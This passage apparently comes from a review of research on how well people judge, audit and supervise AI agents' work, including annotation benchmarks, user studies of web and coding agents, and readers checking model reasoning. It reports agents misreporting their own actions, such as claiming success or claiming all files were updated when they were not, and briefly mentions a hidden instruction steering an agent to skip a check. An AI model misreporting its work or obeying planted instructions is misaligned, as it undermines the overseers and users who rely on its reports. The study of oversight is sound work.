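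Evaluators do not appear to have simply deferred to the verifier. In 18 runs the verifier had failed work that the evaluators passed, and the final label changed to match the verifier's in 12 of them. The verifier had passed work that the evaluators failed in four runs, and that total did not change. Evaluators who always deferred would have changed their labels in both directions, but four runs are too few to prove much, and a specific objection gives an evaluator something to check, which a pass without objections does not. After the second round, two evaluators still disagreed on 18 runs, so in each of those one of them must have rejected the verifier's verdict after reading its reasons.

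Ordinary inconsistency is also a poor explanation. Only three of the 34 changes were from failure to success, and there would have been more if evaluators had changed their minds at random.

However, 33 of the 34 changes moved towards the verifier's verdict, and the study's design does not rule out that evaluators were deferring to it. The second round asked people whether they agreed with a verdict they had just read. No comparison group reviewed the runs again without the verifier's help, so it is unclear how many failures the evaluators would have found by rereading. The researchers also did not insert false objections to see whether evaluators would reject them, which would have been the most direct test of deference.

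This verifier errs mainly by being too strict, so false objections are a concern. On the 140 runs that in-house experts labelled, it failed 32% of the runs the experts had passed and passed only 1% of those they had failed. The experts may have overlooked errors in some of the disputed runs. But where the experts were right, an evaluator who always accepted the verifier's objections would change correct passes to incorrect failures.

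The verdicts probably changed for more than one reason, and missed failures probably explain many of the changes. Rosset and colleagues report no independent check of the new verdicts, so the exact share is unknown. An expert who had not seen the verifier's output could have reviewed the runs, 34 at most, in a few days. Until someone does this, the second set of labels is evidence of what people accept when a machine points it out, but it doesn't show whether such help makes evaluators more accurate in general.

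### A second look at AgentRewardBench

Rosset and colleagues also had one of their experts review 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's evaluators had labelled as successes. The expert examined the actions, the agent's reasoning and the screenshots, and disputed eight of the labels. In one disputed run, the agent had to open the item on a page that had a desktop screenshot as its picture. It opened a listing for a spring mattress, which had a phone screenshot as its picture.

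The expert considered eight of the 30 accepted runs flawed, or about 27%. The paper calls this a false positive rate, though it is a share of accepted runs rather than of all flawed runs. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 14% to 44%.

It is unclear how many of the eight labels are mistakes. The expert applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, which count unsupported claims and unrequested side effects as failures, and evaluators using a more lenient standard could reasonably have passed some of these runs. The label on the mattress run looks wrong under any standard. Only one person did the audit, and nobody else checked their verdicts. The audit also covered only runs that the original evaluators had passed, so it gives no estimate of how many sound runs they had rejected.

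The original evaluators could agree 89.3% of the time and still make errors on this scale. In 707 of the 1,302 runs, the agent exceeded its step budget, and the evaluators marked 94% of those runs as failures. Many of them were probably easy to judge, which would raise overall agreement without showing how often evaluators agree on harder cases. The agent ended the other 595 runs itself, and the evaluators marked 312 of those as successes. If the expert's findings held for all 312, about 83 labels would change, and the success rate for the 595 runs would fall from 52% to 38%.

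Researchers use these labels to grade automated judges, so a judge can also lose a point for a correct verdict when the label is wrong. For example, any judge that marked the mattress run as a failure would have lost a point.

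## Can evaluators find the step where a long run went wrong?

Evaluators agree much less often about where a run went wrong than about whether it succeeded. In *LongRCA Bench*, annotators searched failed runs for the root-cause step. Two annotators who read the same run chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. They knew the run had failed and could see the result of the automatic check it had failed. Someone supervising an agent as it works usually has neither piece of information.

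### How far apart the annotators were

The work in these runs passes between several roles. A trip-planning run, for example, has separate agents for transport, lodging and food, a manager that coordinates them and a verifier that checks their results. The annotators therefore had to name both the root-cause step and the role responsible, and cite evidence from the record for each. One annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

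After a practice round on 100 runs, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,343 usable annotations of 1,041 runs. Of these runs, 294 had two or three annotators, which gives 310 pairs of annotations to compare.

| | Pairs | Same role | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main round, all pairs | 310 | 66.1% | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Main round, pairs who blamed the same role | 205 | 100% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
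| Main round, pairs who blamed different roles | 105 | 0% | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |
| Practice round, all pairs | 296 | 53.7% | 24.7% | 37.8% | 46.6% |

The annotators did far better than guessing, since two people who picked steps at random from a 156-step run would match less than 1% of the time. But of the 185 pairs who chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other.

The 66.1% agreement on roles is harder to interpret because it combines five kinds of run, and some have more roles that could be at fault than others. If annotators assigned blame at random, in the same proportions as the final labels, they would agree about 18% of the time on the trip-planning runs, which have up to seven roles, and about 71% of the time on the runs from VitaBench, a set of service tasks with only two roles.

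The name attached to a step can also mislead evaluators. In one software run, the log lists step 133 under the computer terminal, but the step contains a report from the agent that was making the changes. That agent claimed success although a required configuration file was missing. The final label attributes the error to the agent, but an annotator who relied on the name in the log would have blamed the terminal.

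### The lodging error, step by step

The lodging error from the first section shows how much an annotator may have to piece together. The user wanted a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale, costing at most $1,200. The run has 223 steps.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 72 | A search returns prices for several properties without saying whether they are per night. |
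| 73 | The lodging agent records the first property, Clean 1br, at $483 for two nights. |
| 74 | In the same output, it records Lefferts Garden at $317 for two nights. |
| 75–77 | It records three more properties in the same way. |
| 78–79 | The system confirms that it has stored the notes. |
| 83 | The lodging agent recommends Lefferts Garden and calculates that $172 of the budget remains. |
| 86 | The planner assigns the $172 to food and activities. |
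| Later | The verifier approves the budget. After a change of transport it checks the lodging again and keeps $317 as the price of both nights. |
| Near the end | The manager finds an arithmetic slip in the money for food and activities and changes $357 to $257. It leaves the lodging at $317. |
| 220 | The final itinerary lists Lefferts Garden for both nights and gives no price for it. |

The task comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark that defines lodging prices as nightly rates. Two nights at Lefferts Garden therefore cost $634. With flights at $596, the trip comes to $1,230 before meals. At step 83, when the agent calculated that $172 remained, the plan was already $145 over budget.

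None of the later checks required looking up the price again, and the final itinerary omits it. An annotator who returns to step 72 will still find no unit there and will need to know the benchmark's rule.

An annotator who tried to explain the official result would also have looked for a different mistake. TravelPlanner's automatic check failed this run because the plan broke commonsense requirements, and it never ran the budget test. When a run has two independent faults, two careful readers can therefore start in different places.

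### Which step counts as the one that went wrong

Researchers also define the step where a run went wrong differently. According to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, their own dataset and Who&When both define it as the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant, another dataset of failed runs, defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. *Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents, marks the decisive error, the point after which runs do not recover in practice, and the first observable sign of trouble.

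These definitions pick out neighbouring steps in the invented Turin run, but in the lodging run the steps can be almost 150 apart. Zhang and colleagues label only step 73, so the other entries in the last column come from applying the definitions to their account of the run.

| Definition | Turin run | Lodging run |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Step 5, where the agent misreads the fare | Step 73 |
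| Point of no return | Step 6, if the bookings are not refundable | Step 220 |
| First visible sign | Step 7, where the two charges exceed €400 | Step 73 for a reader who knows that prices are nightly, otherwise perhaps nowhere |

The point of no return comes late in the lodging run because the agents were only making a plan, and any of them could have corrected the price until the system delivered the itinerary. But an evaluator could also take "inevitable" to mean that this particular system had lost its last realistic chance to correct the price. That evaluator might choose the verifier's second check, since nothing after it was likely to make the agents reconsider the price.

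When an agent acts on the world, the point of no return is easier to find. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that had to order one trophy for each of ten award categories. It miscounted the categories as nine, which was the decisive error, and then ordered nine trophies, which was the point of no return. In another trophy order, an agent reached the final review page and then clicked the same spot more than 60 times without placing the order. The first useless click did no harm by itself, and no single click stands out as the cause of the failure, since the run could still have succeeded until too few steps remained to finish the order.

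Hu and colleagues also measured how many steps passed between the root cause and the first explicit evidence of the error. They had the correct value for every stage of each task, so a program could compare each failed run with those values and propose a root cause, which human annotators then checked. Across 619 failed runs by six agents, the median delay was 17 steps. The error became explicit in 602 of those runs, and in 361 of them only at the final step. In one run, the agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3, and the mistake became explicit at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished. An annotator looking for the root cause and another looking for the first visible sign could both correctly label that run and still be 40 steps apart.

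### Different rules or missed evidence?

The annotators in *LongRCA Bench* all had the same written definition, so their disagreements should not be due to some looking for the point of no return and others for the first error. The definition still leaves room for judgment. In the lodging run, an annotator could reasonably choose step 74, where the agent recorded the property it later selected. The price recorded at step 73 was for a room that nobody booked, and there is no evidence in the log that this record influenced the one at step 74. Zhang and colleagues choose step 73 because the same misreading begins there.

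Annotators can disagree more widely when one agent instructs another. In one software run, the instruction at step 27 asked for a new parser (a component that reads structured text) but did not say to connect it to the function that needed it. The final label marks the instruction as the error. From the same evidence, an annotator who thought a competent programmer should have noticed the omission would have blamed a different agent at a later step.

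Other disagreements probably come from evidence that one annotator missed. The average record in the benchmark contains about 182,000 characters, which would be around 30,000 words of ordinary English, or two hours of reading at a normal pace. This estimate is rough because the records include tool results and code, and a practised reader can skip much of both. Still, nobody reads a whole record of that length closely in 30 to 40 minutes.

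To help annotators navigate the run, a language model wrote factual summaries of each part, with instructions not to judge the cause. Such summaries save time, but an accurate one such as "recorded five properties with two-night prices" would have made the lodging error look like routine work. Both members of a pair could use the same kind of summary, so they could also overlook the same thing and agree.

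After the practice round, Zhang and colleagues improved how annotators moved through the record, searched for causes and noted their evidence, but left the definition and decision rules unchanged. Agreement on the exact step rose from 24.7% to 40.3% in the next round. This suggests that the definition was not the only problem and that better searching helped. But the two rounds covered different runs, and the annotators had more experience by the second, so some of the rise may have other causes.

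The pairs who blamed different roles seem the most likely to have found different errors. Their choices were a median of 42 steps apart, compared with 0 for pairs who blamed the same role. But an instruction and its faulty execution may also be 42 steps apart, so distance alone can't show whether two annotators found different errors. A direct test would be to show each annotator the other's reasons. Someone who had missed a piece of evidence would probably change their answer, while someone who drew the boundary differently would keep it. The experts who settled the disagreements read both sets of reasons, but the paper doesn't report how many disagreements were of each kind.

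### How the final labels were settled

Where annotators had given the same role or step, Zhang and colleagues kept that answer. For the rest, two experts reviewed the task, the full record, the automatic result and the annotators' reasons, and chose the label that best fitted the definition. A final review of all 1,200 runs, including those from the practice round, removed 60 because the cause remained ambiguous, the label was invalid or the evidence was too weak.

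If the final labels are correct, these rules limit how accurate individual annotators can have been. When two annotators choose different steps, at most one can match the final label. Annotators in these pairs therefore matched it at most 70% of the time on average (the 40.3% on which both agreed, plus half of the remaining 59.7%). The true figure is lower if the experts sometimes chose a third step. It can hardly be below 40% unless the last review overturned answers that both annotators had given.

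Most runs never went through this comparison, because 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round (72%) had only one usable annotation. For these runs, the last review could reject a poorly supported label but had no competing answer to consider. The pairs show that a second reader would often have supplied one. Zhang and colleagues say that their agreement figures do not estimate the accuracy of the final labels.

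Some labels may also mark an error that never happened. The benchmark includes 128 failed runs on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. A run that failed only because its test rejects correct programs may have no root cause. The rules allow an annotator to blame the task only if its instruction explicitly contradicts the official test and the record contains both texts. The final labels attribute the failure to a human in three of the 128 runs. Annotators had to name a step in each of the other 125, and nobody has checked how many of those involved a broken task.

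### Easier questions about the same failures

Other datasets avoid part of this difficulty. In Who&When, evaluators identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, but half of its 184 runs have ten steps or fewer, compared with a median of 145 in *LongRCA Bench*. In TRAIL, evaluators label each faulty part of a run with an error type and an estimate of its impact, so they don't have to decide which fault came first. MP-Bench allows more than one plausible step, which seems a fair response to cases like steps 73 and 74. Who&When Pro contains deliberately inserted errors, so their locations are known, but its runs average only 7.5 steps.

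*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels the kind of failure in a run but not the step where it occurred. The dataset contains 1,000 simulated runs, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe run has one label for the source of the risk, one for the failure mode (the main unsafe behaviour) and one for the resulting harm. Annotators choose from 14 failure modes, and when several fit, they pick the one most central to the chain of events. In one example, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. Deciding whether the agent's main failure was obeying the instruction or skipping the check is partly a matter of emphasis.

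A program generated the runs with intended labels, and five reviewers then audited the whole dataset. They changed only five of the 1,000 verdicts on whether a run was safe, but they made 165 corrections to the finer labels, spread over 129 of the unsafe runs, or about a quarter of them. This fits the pattern that people find it easier to tell that something went wrong than to tell what it was. However, the reviewers were correcting labels that came with the runs, so these figures don't measure agreement between people. The reviewers may also have accepted some labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

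Programmers and test designers often need even less detail. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers examined failed trial runs while building a set of programming tasks that require agents to look at the running software. The reviewers looked for the step at which the agent lost track of relevant evidence or made a wrong repair. They also considered whether the task, the software environment or the test had caused the failure. If the agent had caused it, they traced the failure to observation, reasoning or implementation and used that finding to design an easier version of the task. For that purpose, being off by a few steps would make little difference.

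### Automated methods on the same runs

Automated methods also do poorly at this task. Zhang and colleagues tested six on the full benchmark, using a small language model. The best, which was their own, identified the exact root-cause step in 24.1% of runs, and the next best did so in 13.2%. On a sample of 200 runs, their method reached 30% to 32% with the stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

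The 24.1% is not directly comparable with the 40.3% for human pairs, so the gap doesn't show that people are 16 points better. The 24.1% comes from comparing a method with the final labels on all 1,140 runs, and the 40.3% comes from comparing two fallible people with each other on 294 of them. The annotators had also seen the official result, which the automated methods saw only if it appeared in the record.

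The 294 runs with several annotators allow a fairer comparison. On these runs, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly replaced the final label with one randomly chosen annotator's answer. Their method matched that annotator's step 23.5% of the time on average, while a second annotator matched it about 40% of the time. The annotators therefore agreed with each other more often than the method agreed with them, but they had also shared a training round and a definition that they had discussed or practised together.

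The same exercise suggests that disputed labels may be good enough for ranking methods. In all 10,000 random draws, the method that did best against the final labels also did best against the individual annotators' answers. A developer who wants to repair one particular run has less reason to trust a single annotator's choice of step.

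## Do people notice an agent's errors when nothing signals a failure?

The annotators who searched for root-cause steps knew that every run had failed. Someone who supervises an agent in daily use usually sees a finished result and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. In the user studies closest to this situation, people missed about half of the errors.

A silent defect is an error that triggers no failed test, error message or other visible sign. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes one from Lovable, a service that builds applications from a user's description. Its agent wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications went live with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

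Silent defects often leave evidence in the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the model found information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These figures depend on the model's reading of the runs and describe agents rather than human readers, but they suggest that a careful evaluator would often have evidence to find.

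### Supervising a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used AI agents before. The agent worked in a web browser through Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser at any time.

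In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could correct the agent and try again, so the results reflect both the person and the agent.

| Task | Failed attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
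| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the youth price |

In the pizza task, the participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that all three items were in the cart and believed it, even though the browser window beside the log showed that they weren't all there.

In some of these failures, people noticed the error. The agent guessed the youth price in six attempts, and three participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The researchers also counted failures leniently. Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, but the count of failures excluded three lists that were reasonable alternatives and one with an error that the participant had noticed and accepted.

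The agent also made choices nobody had asked for. It assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Several participants looked mainly at the final result and opened the record only if something in the result seemed wrong. Reviewers who work this way save a lot of reading, but they can't catch an error that leaves the result looking normal.

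### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation design explained the answer in a short text that linked each claim to the screenshots supporting it. The Specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had reportedly met.

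Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished runs. They could answer that the result was correct, incorrect, or that they had too little information. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Design | Flawed runs judged correctly | Sound runs judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
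| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Across the three designs, participants correctly judged 92% of the sound runs and 52% of the flawed ones. The ranking of the designs is less certain because each had its own tasks, only two of them flawed, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the difference between designs. Participants also spent longer with the Specification.

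People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others said there was evidence for each claim, although they had not looked at all of it. A flowchart may encourage this trust, because it shows that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread the price there. Participants still wanted to see the process. They went back to the full record eight times with the Specification, which separates the answer most from the steps behind it, compared with four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation design.

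### A faster interface with more false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the Specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight runs, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the runs in each set were flawed. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use the web freely.

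The researchers compared the displays with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the ordinary spread in the data:

g = (average with new display − average with old display) / standard deviation × small-sample correction

For example, participants who correctly rejected a flawed run took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. The 41-second difference is about two thirds of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds. The correction changes this only slightly, giving a g of −0.65. The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

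| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all runs | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time, all runs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when participants found the error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 |
| Confidence when participants missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

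The published averages also imply that participants found 13 of 24 errors with each display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because participants wrongly rejected two fewer sound runs. With the new display, participants were more confident after missing an error than after finding one.

Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on errors found runs from −1.54 to 0.12, and the interval for confidence in missed errors runs from about zero to 1.88. Both calculations treat the judgments as independent, but the same 12 people made all of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

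Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had placed the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

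### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the same problem in programming. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed the automatic checks in the other two, where a comment explained the fault. Participants could submit their work only after the checks passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only the basic functions.

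Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, they noticed 32 (45%) and fixed 28 (39%). They had little trouble with visible failures, as one would expect when a message describes the fault and nobody can continue without fixing it.

How often participants fixed a defect depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. Only one of 12 fixed a program that was supposed to merge overlapping class bookings in the same room but also merged back-to-back classes, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall rate of 39% is for the six defects tested and may be quite different for others.

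Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at checking it.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness with single pieces of code. In the study, 86 programmers judged whether short statements written by a language model correctly described what a function's result must satisfy. They were right about 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, where guessing would have done as well. They were about equally confident in both cases.

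### How the checking failed

Most of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did more than run the required checks. The researchers reconstructed what happened in each task from logs, messages and video.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
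| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect through a targeted test and repaired it | 26 |
| Repaired the defect without a targeted test | 2 |

The billing task shows the difference between these checks. The program should add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the faulty version ignored refunds as if they were cancellations. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code", would probably not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge covers a real requirement but produces no diagnostic evidence, because the program handles cancellations correctly. A test with a €50 charge and a €50 refund would produce such evidence, because the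 balance should be zero and the faulty program would return €50. The participant must still recognise that €50 is wrong. In five tasks, participants had evidence of this kind and misread it.

Participants had more trouble thinking of what might be wrong than recognising a defect once they had evidence of it. In 29 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant never went beyond the required checks or generic ones. When participants did produce revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 tasks.

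Participants often left that checking to the agent or to the tests. One ran the test cases and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found the same habit among developers, some of whom treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

Halfway through the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. In the second half, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects they came across, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and suspicion probably explains another part, since one participant concluded from the results that there "might be a trap in the questions".

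Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful. But participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If the extra care had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so much of the drop may be chance.

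### Feeling careful and being careful

Participants in the programming study were nearly as confident when they left a defect unrepaired as when they repaired it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unrepaired (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for unrepaired ones in the first half, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Seeing their earlier mistakes barely changed this pattern.

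People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparisons within the same person. People who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than others.

Tasks in which participants fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They may have been reading and thinking, which a count of clicks and keystrokes would miss.

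Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, but the rate of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) did not consistently separate success from failure. Overall, participants made 147 fixations per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when it survived. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute in the successful task. The overall difference probably reflected differences between people rather than differences in care. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not separate success from failure either.

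### When a reasonable process replaces a check

People in both sets of studies accepted flawed work because the agent's approach looked sensible. The web agent had a logical plan and screenshots to support it, and the coding agent's program had the right structure and passed its tests. But the agents made their errors in carrying out particular steps, and a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carries it out correctly. The line in the pizza log would have been the same with two items in the cart or three, so the participant had to look at the cart to know how many there were.

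A reasonable process is still some evidence of a correct result, and participants also cited it when they accepted sound work. But people can't use it to tell a good run from a run with one bad step. This account of why people missed errors relies largely on explanations they gave afterwards, which may not be the real reasons for their decisions. A stronger test would show the same error to two groups, one seeing it in a sensible process and the other in a clumsy one.

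Watching an agent can also narrow what a person sees. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on 16 websites that each contained a manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of an agent called Operator on the other eight. One said of the supervised tasks that the agent had picked an item and "I did not even see other ones". Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone.

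Supervising the agent nevertheless led to better results than working alone. Participants avoided the manipulation more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper counts 14 improvements, but four of these are ties at 100%.) Many stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which protected them even if they had not identified the manipulation.

Operator was probably also responsible for much of this success. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided each of those five between 25% and 82% of the time, and each of the other 11 at least 90% of the time. When Operator asked for confirmation, supervisors knew when to look, but they still had to work out what was wrong.

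### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the result. Researchers set most of the tasks, and nobody had to pay for the wrong aquarium pass or maintain the faulty billing program. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and that important work would get more checking. People who have to live with the result may well be more careful, and they know better what they wanted. But they may also have less time, and no researcher asks them whether the result is correct.

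Users have reported such errors in real work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find 6,623 accounts of agent failures in Reddit posts. In about 10% of these accounts, the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged. We can't estimate how common such failures are from these posts, because people choose what to post and can't describe an error they never noticed.

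The same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five of 23 kinds of failure. Participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 36 participants could describe a specific failure without help, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading examples, participants together recognised all 23 from experience. People who had met a failure also rated it easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but had never met it, perhaps because those who had met it without noticing could not report it.

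Users' silence is also hard to interpret. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the AI's failures in a large collection of ordinary chats. Some of these users probably missed the failure, while others may have seen it and left.

In one case, people did better than the automatic checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in an agent system in regular use, which had 4,286 tests and hundreds of other checks. Nearly all of them kept passing during most of the incidents, and the most productive way to find the failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The collection consists of failures that the tests had missed, so the comparison is biased against the tests. But a person using the product can see what it does without relying on the agent's account of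 its work.

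## Do readers catch mistakes inside an AI's written reasoning?

People who cannot check an AI's result directly can still read the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Untrained readers overlook many errors in this reasoning, especially missing steps. Mathematicians who grade AI-written proofs seem to do much better, though they often disagree about where a proof first goes wrong. All of this evidence comes from single answers and proofs, not full agent runs.

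### Planting errors in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 crowd workers to check a model's moral reasoning. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, then the model's reasoning and its verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Workers first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they were to trust the system with similar judgments.

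The researchers had a language model write sound reasoning for 400 situations, and a second model and two people checked it. They left some texts unchanged and used fixed editing rules to put one error into each of the others. The errors were omissions, which remove a premise or step that the conclusion needs; contradictions, which make the text conflict with itself; and hallucinations, which add a detail that neither the picture nor the description supports. Two annotators then confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the edited texts.

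The examples in this table are invented, and the percentages are from the study:

| Inserted error | Example | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | A man keeps his seat on a bus while an elderly woman stands. His leg is in plaster, so standing would be hard for him. Keeping the seat is acceptable. | 15.5% |
| Omission | The sentence about his leg is missing. | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | A later sentence claims that he could easily stand. | 69.0% |
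| Hallucination | An added sentence claims that the woman told him she preferred to stand. | 66.3% |

The first row shows how often workers reported an error in sound reasoning. Some workers who reported an error in a flawed text would probably have done so even if it had been sound, so the increase over the first row is a fairer measure of what they noticed. That increase is 24 points for omissions, 54 for contradictions and 51 for hallucinations. Workers also didn't have to say where the error was, so someone who objected to a correct sentence in a flawed text still counted as having detected the error.

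Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented fact, but they can notice an omission only if they know what should be there. An automated judge that examined unedited reasoning from six models also found omissions more often than any other error. But not every reader who accepts an omission has overlooked it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

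### What trust reveals about checking

Workers who reported an error tended to agree less with the verdict and to trust the system less. The correlation with detection was −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The averages for the flawed texts show the pattern more clearly:

| Text and response | Average agreement | Average trust |
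|---|---|---|
| Flawed text, worker reported an error | 3.30 | 1.99 |
| Flawed text, worker reported no error | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Sound text, all workers | 4.21 | 3.23 |

Workers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as workers who had read sound reasoning. Workers missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with an omission, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations.

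These figures do not show why detection and trust are related. Finding an error is a good reason to trust a system less, but people who like a verdict may also read the argument for it less critically. More sceptical people may both report more errors and give lower ratings. The order of the questions could also have contributed, since workers who had just reported an error might have felt obliged to give low ratings. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes people less attentive.

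Moral questions are also an unusually hard test, because readers have their own opinions about the verdict and no calculation or database can settle who is right. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, so the rates may not apply to reasoning about a train fare or a computer program.

### Can readers tell which step led to which?

To check an argument, a reader has to work out what each statement depends on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested readers on a similar task, identifying which earlier sentence caused a model to write a later one.

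The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. Let M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) be the sentence that model M writes after question q and the first t − 1 sentences of its reasoning. The next sentence, sₜ, depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The models always chose their most probable continuation, so random variation could not cause a difference.

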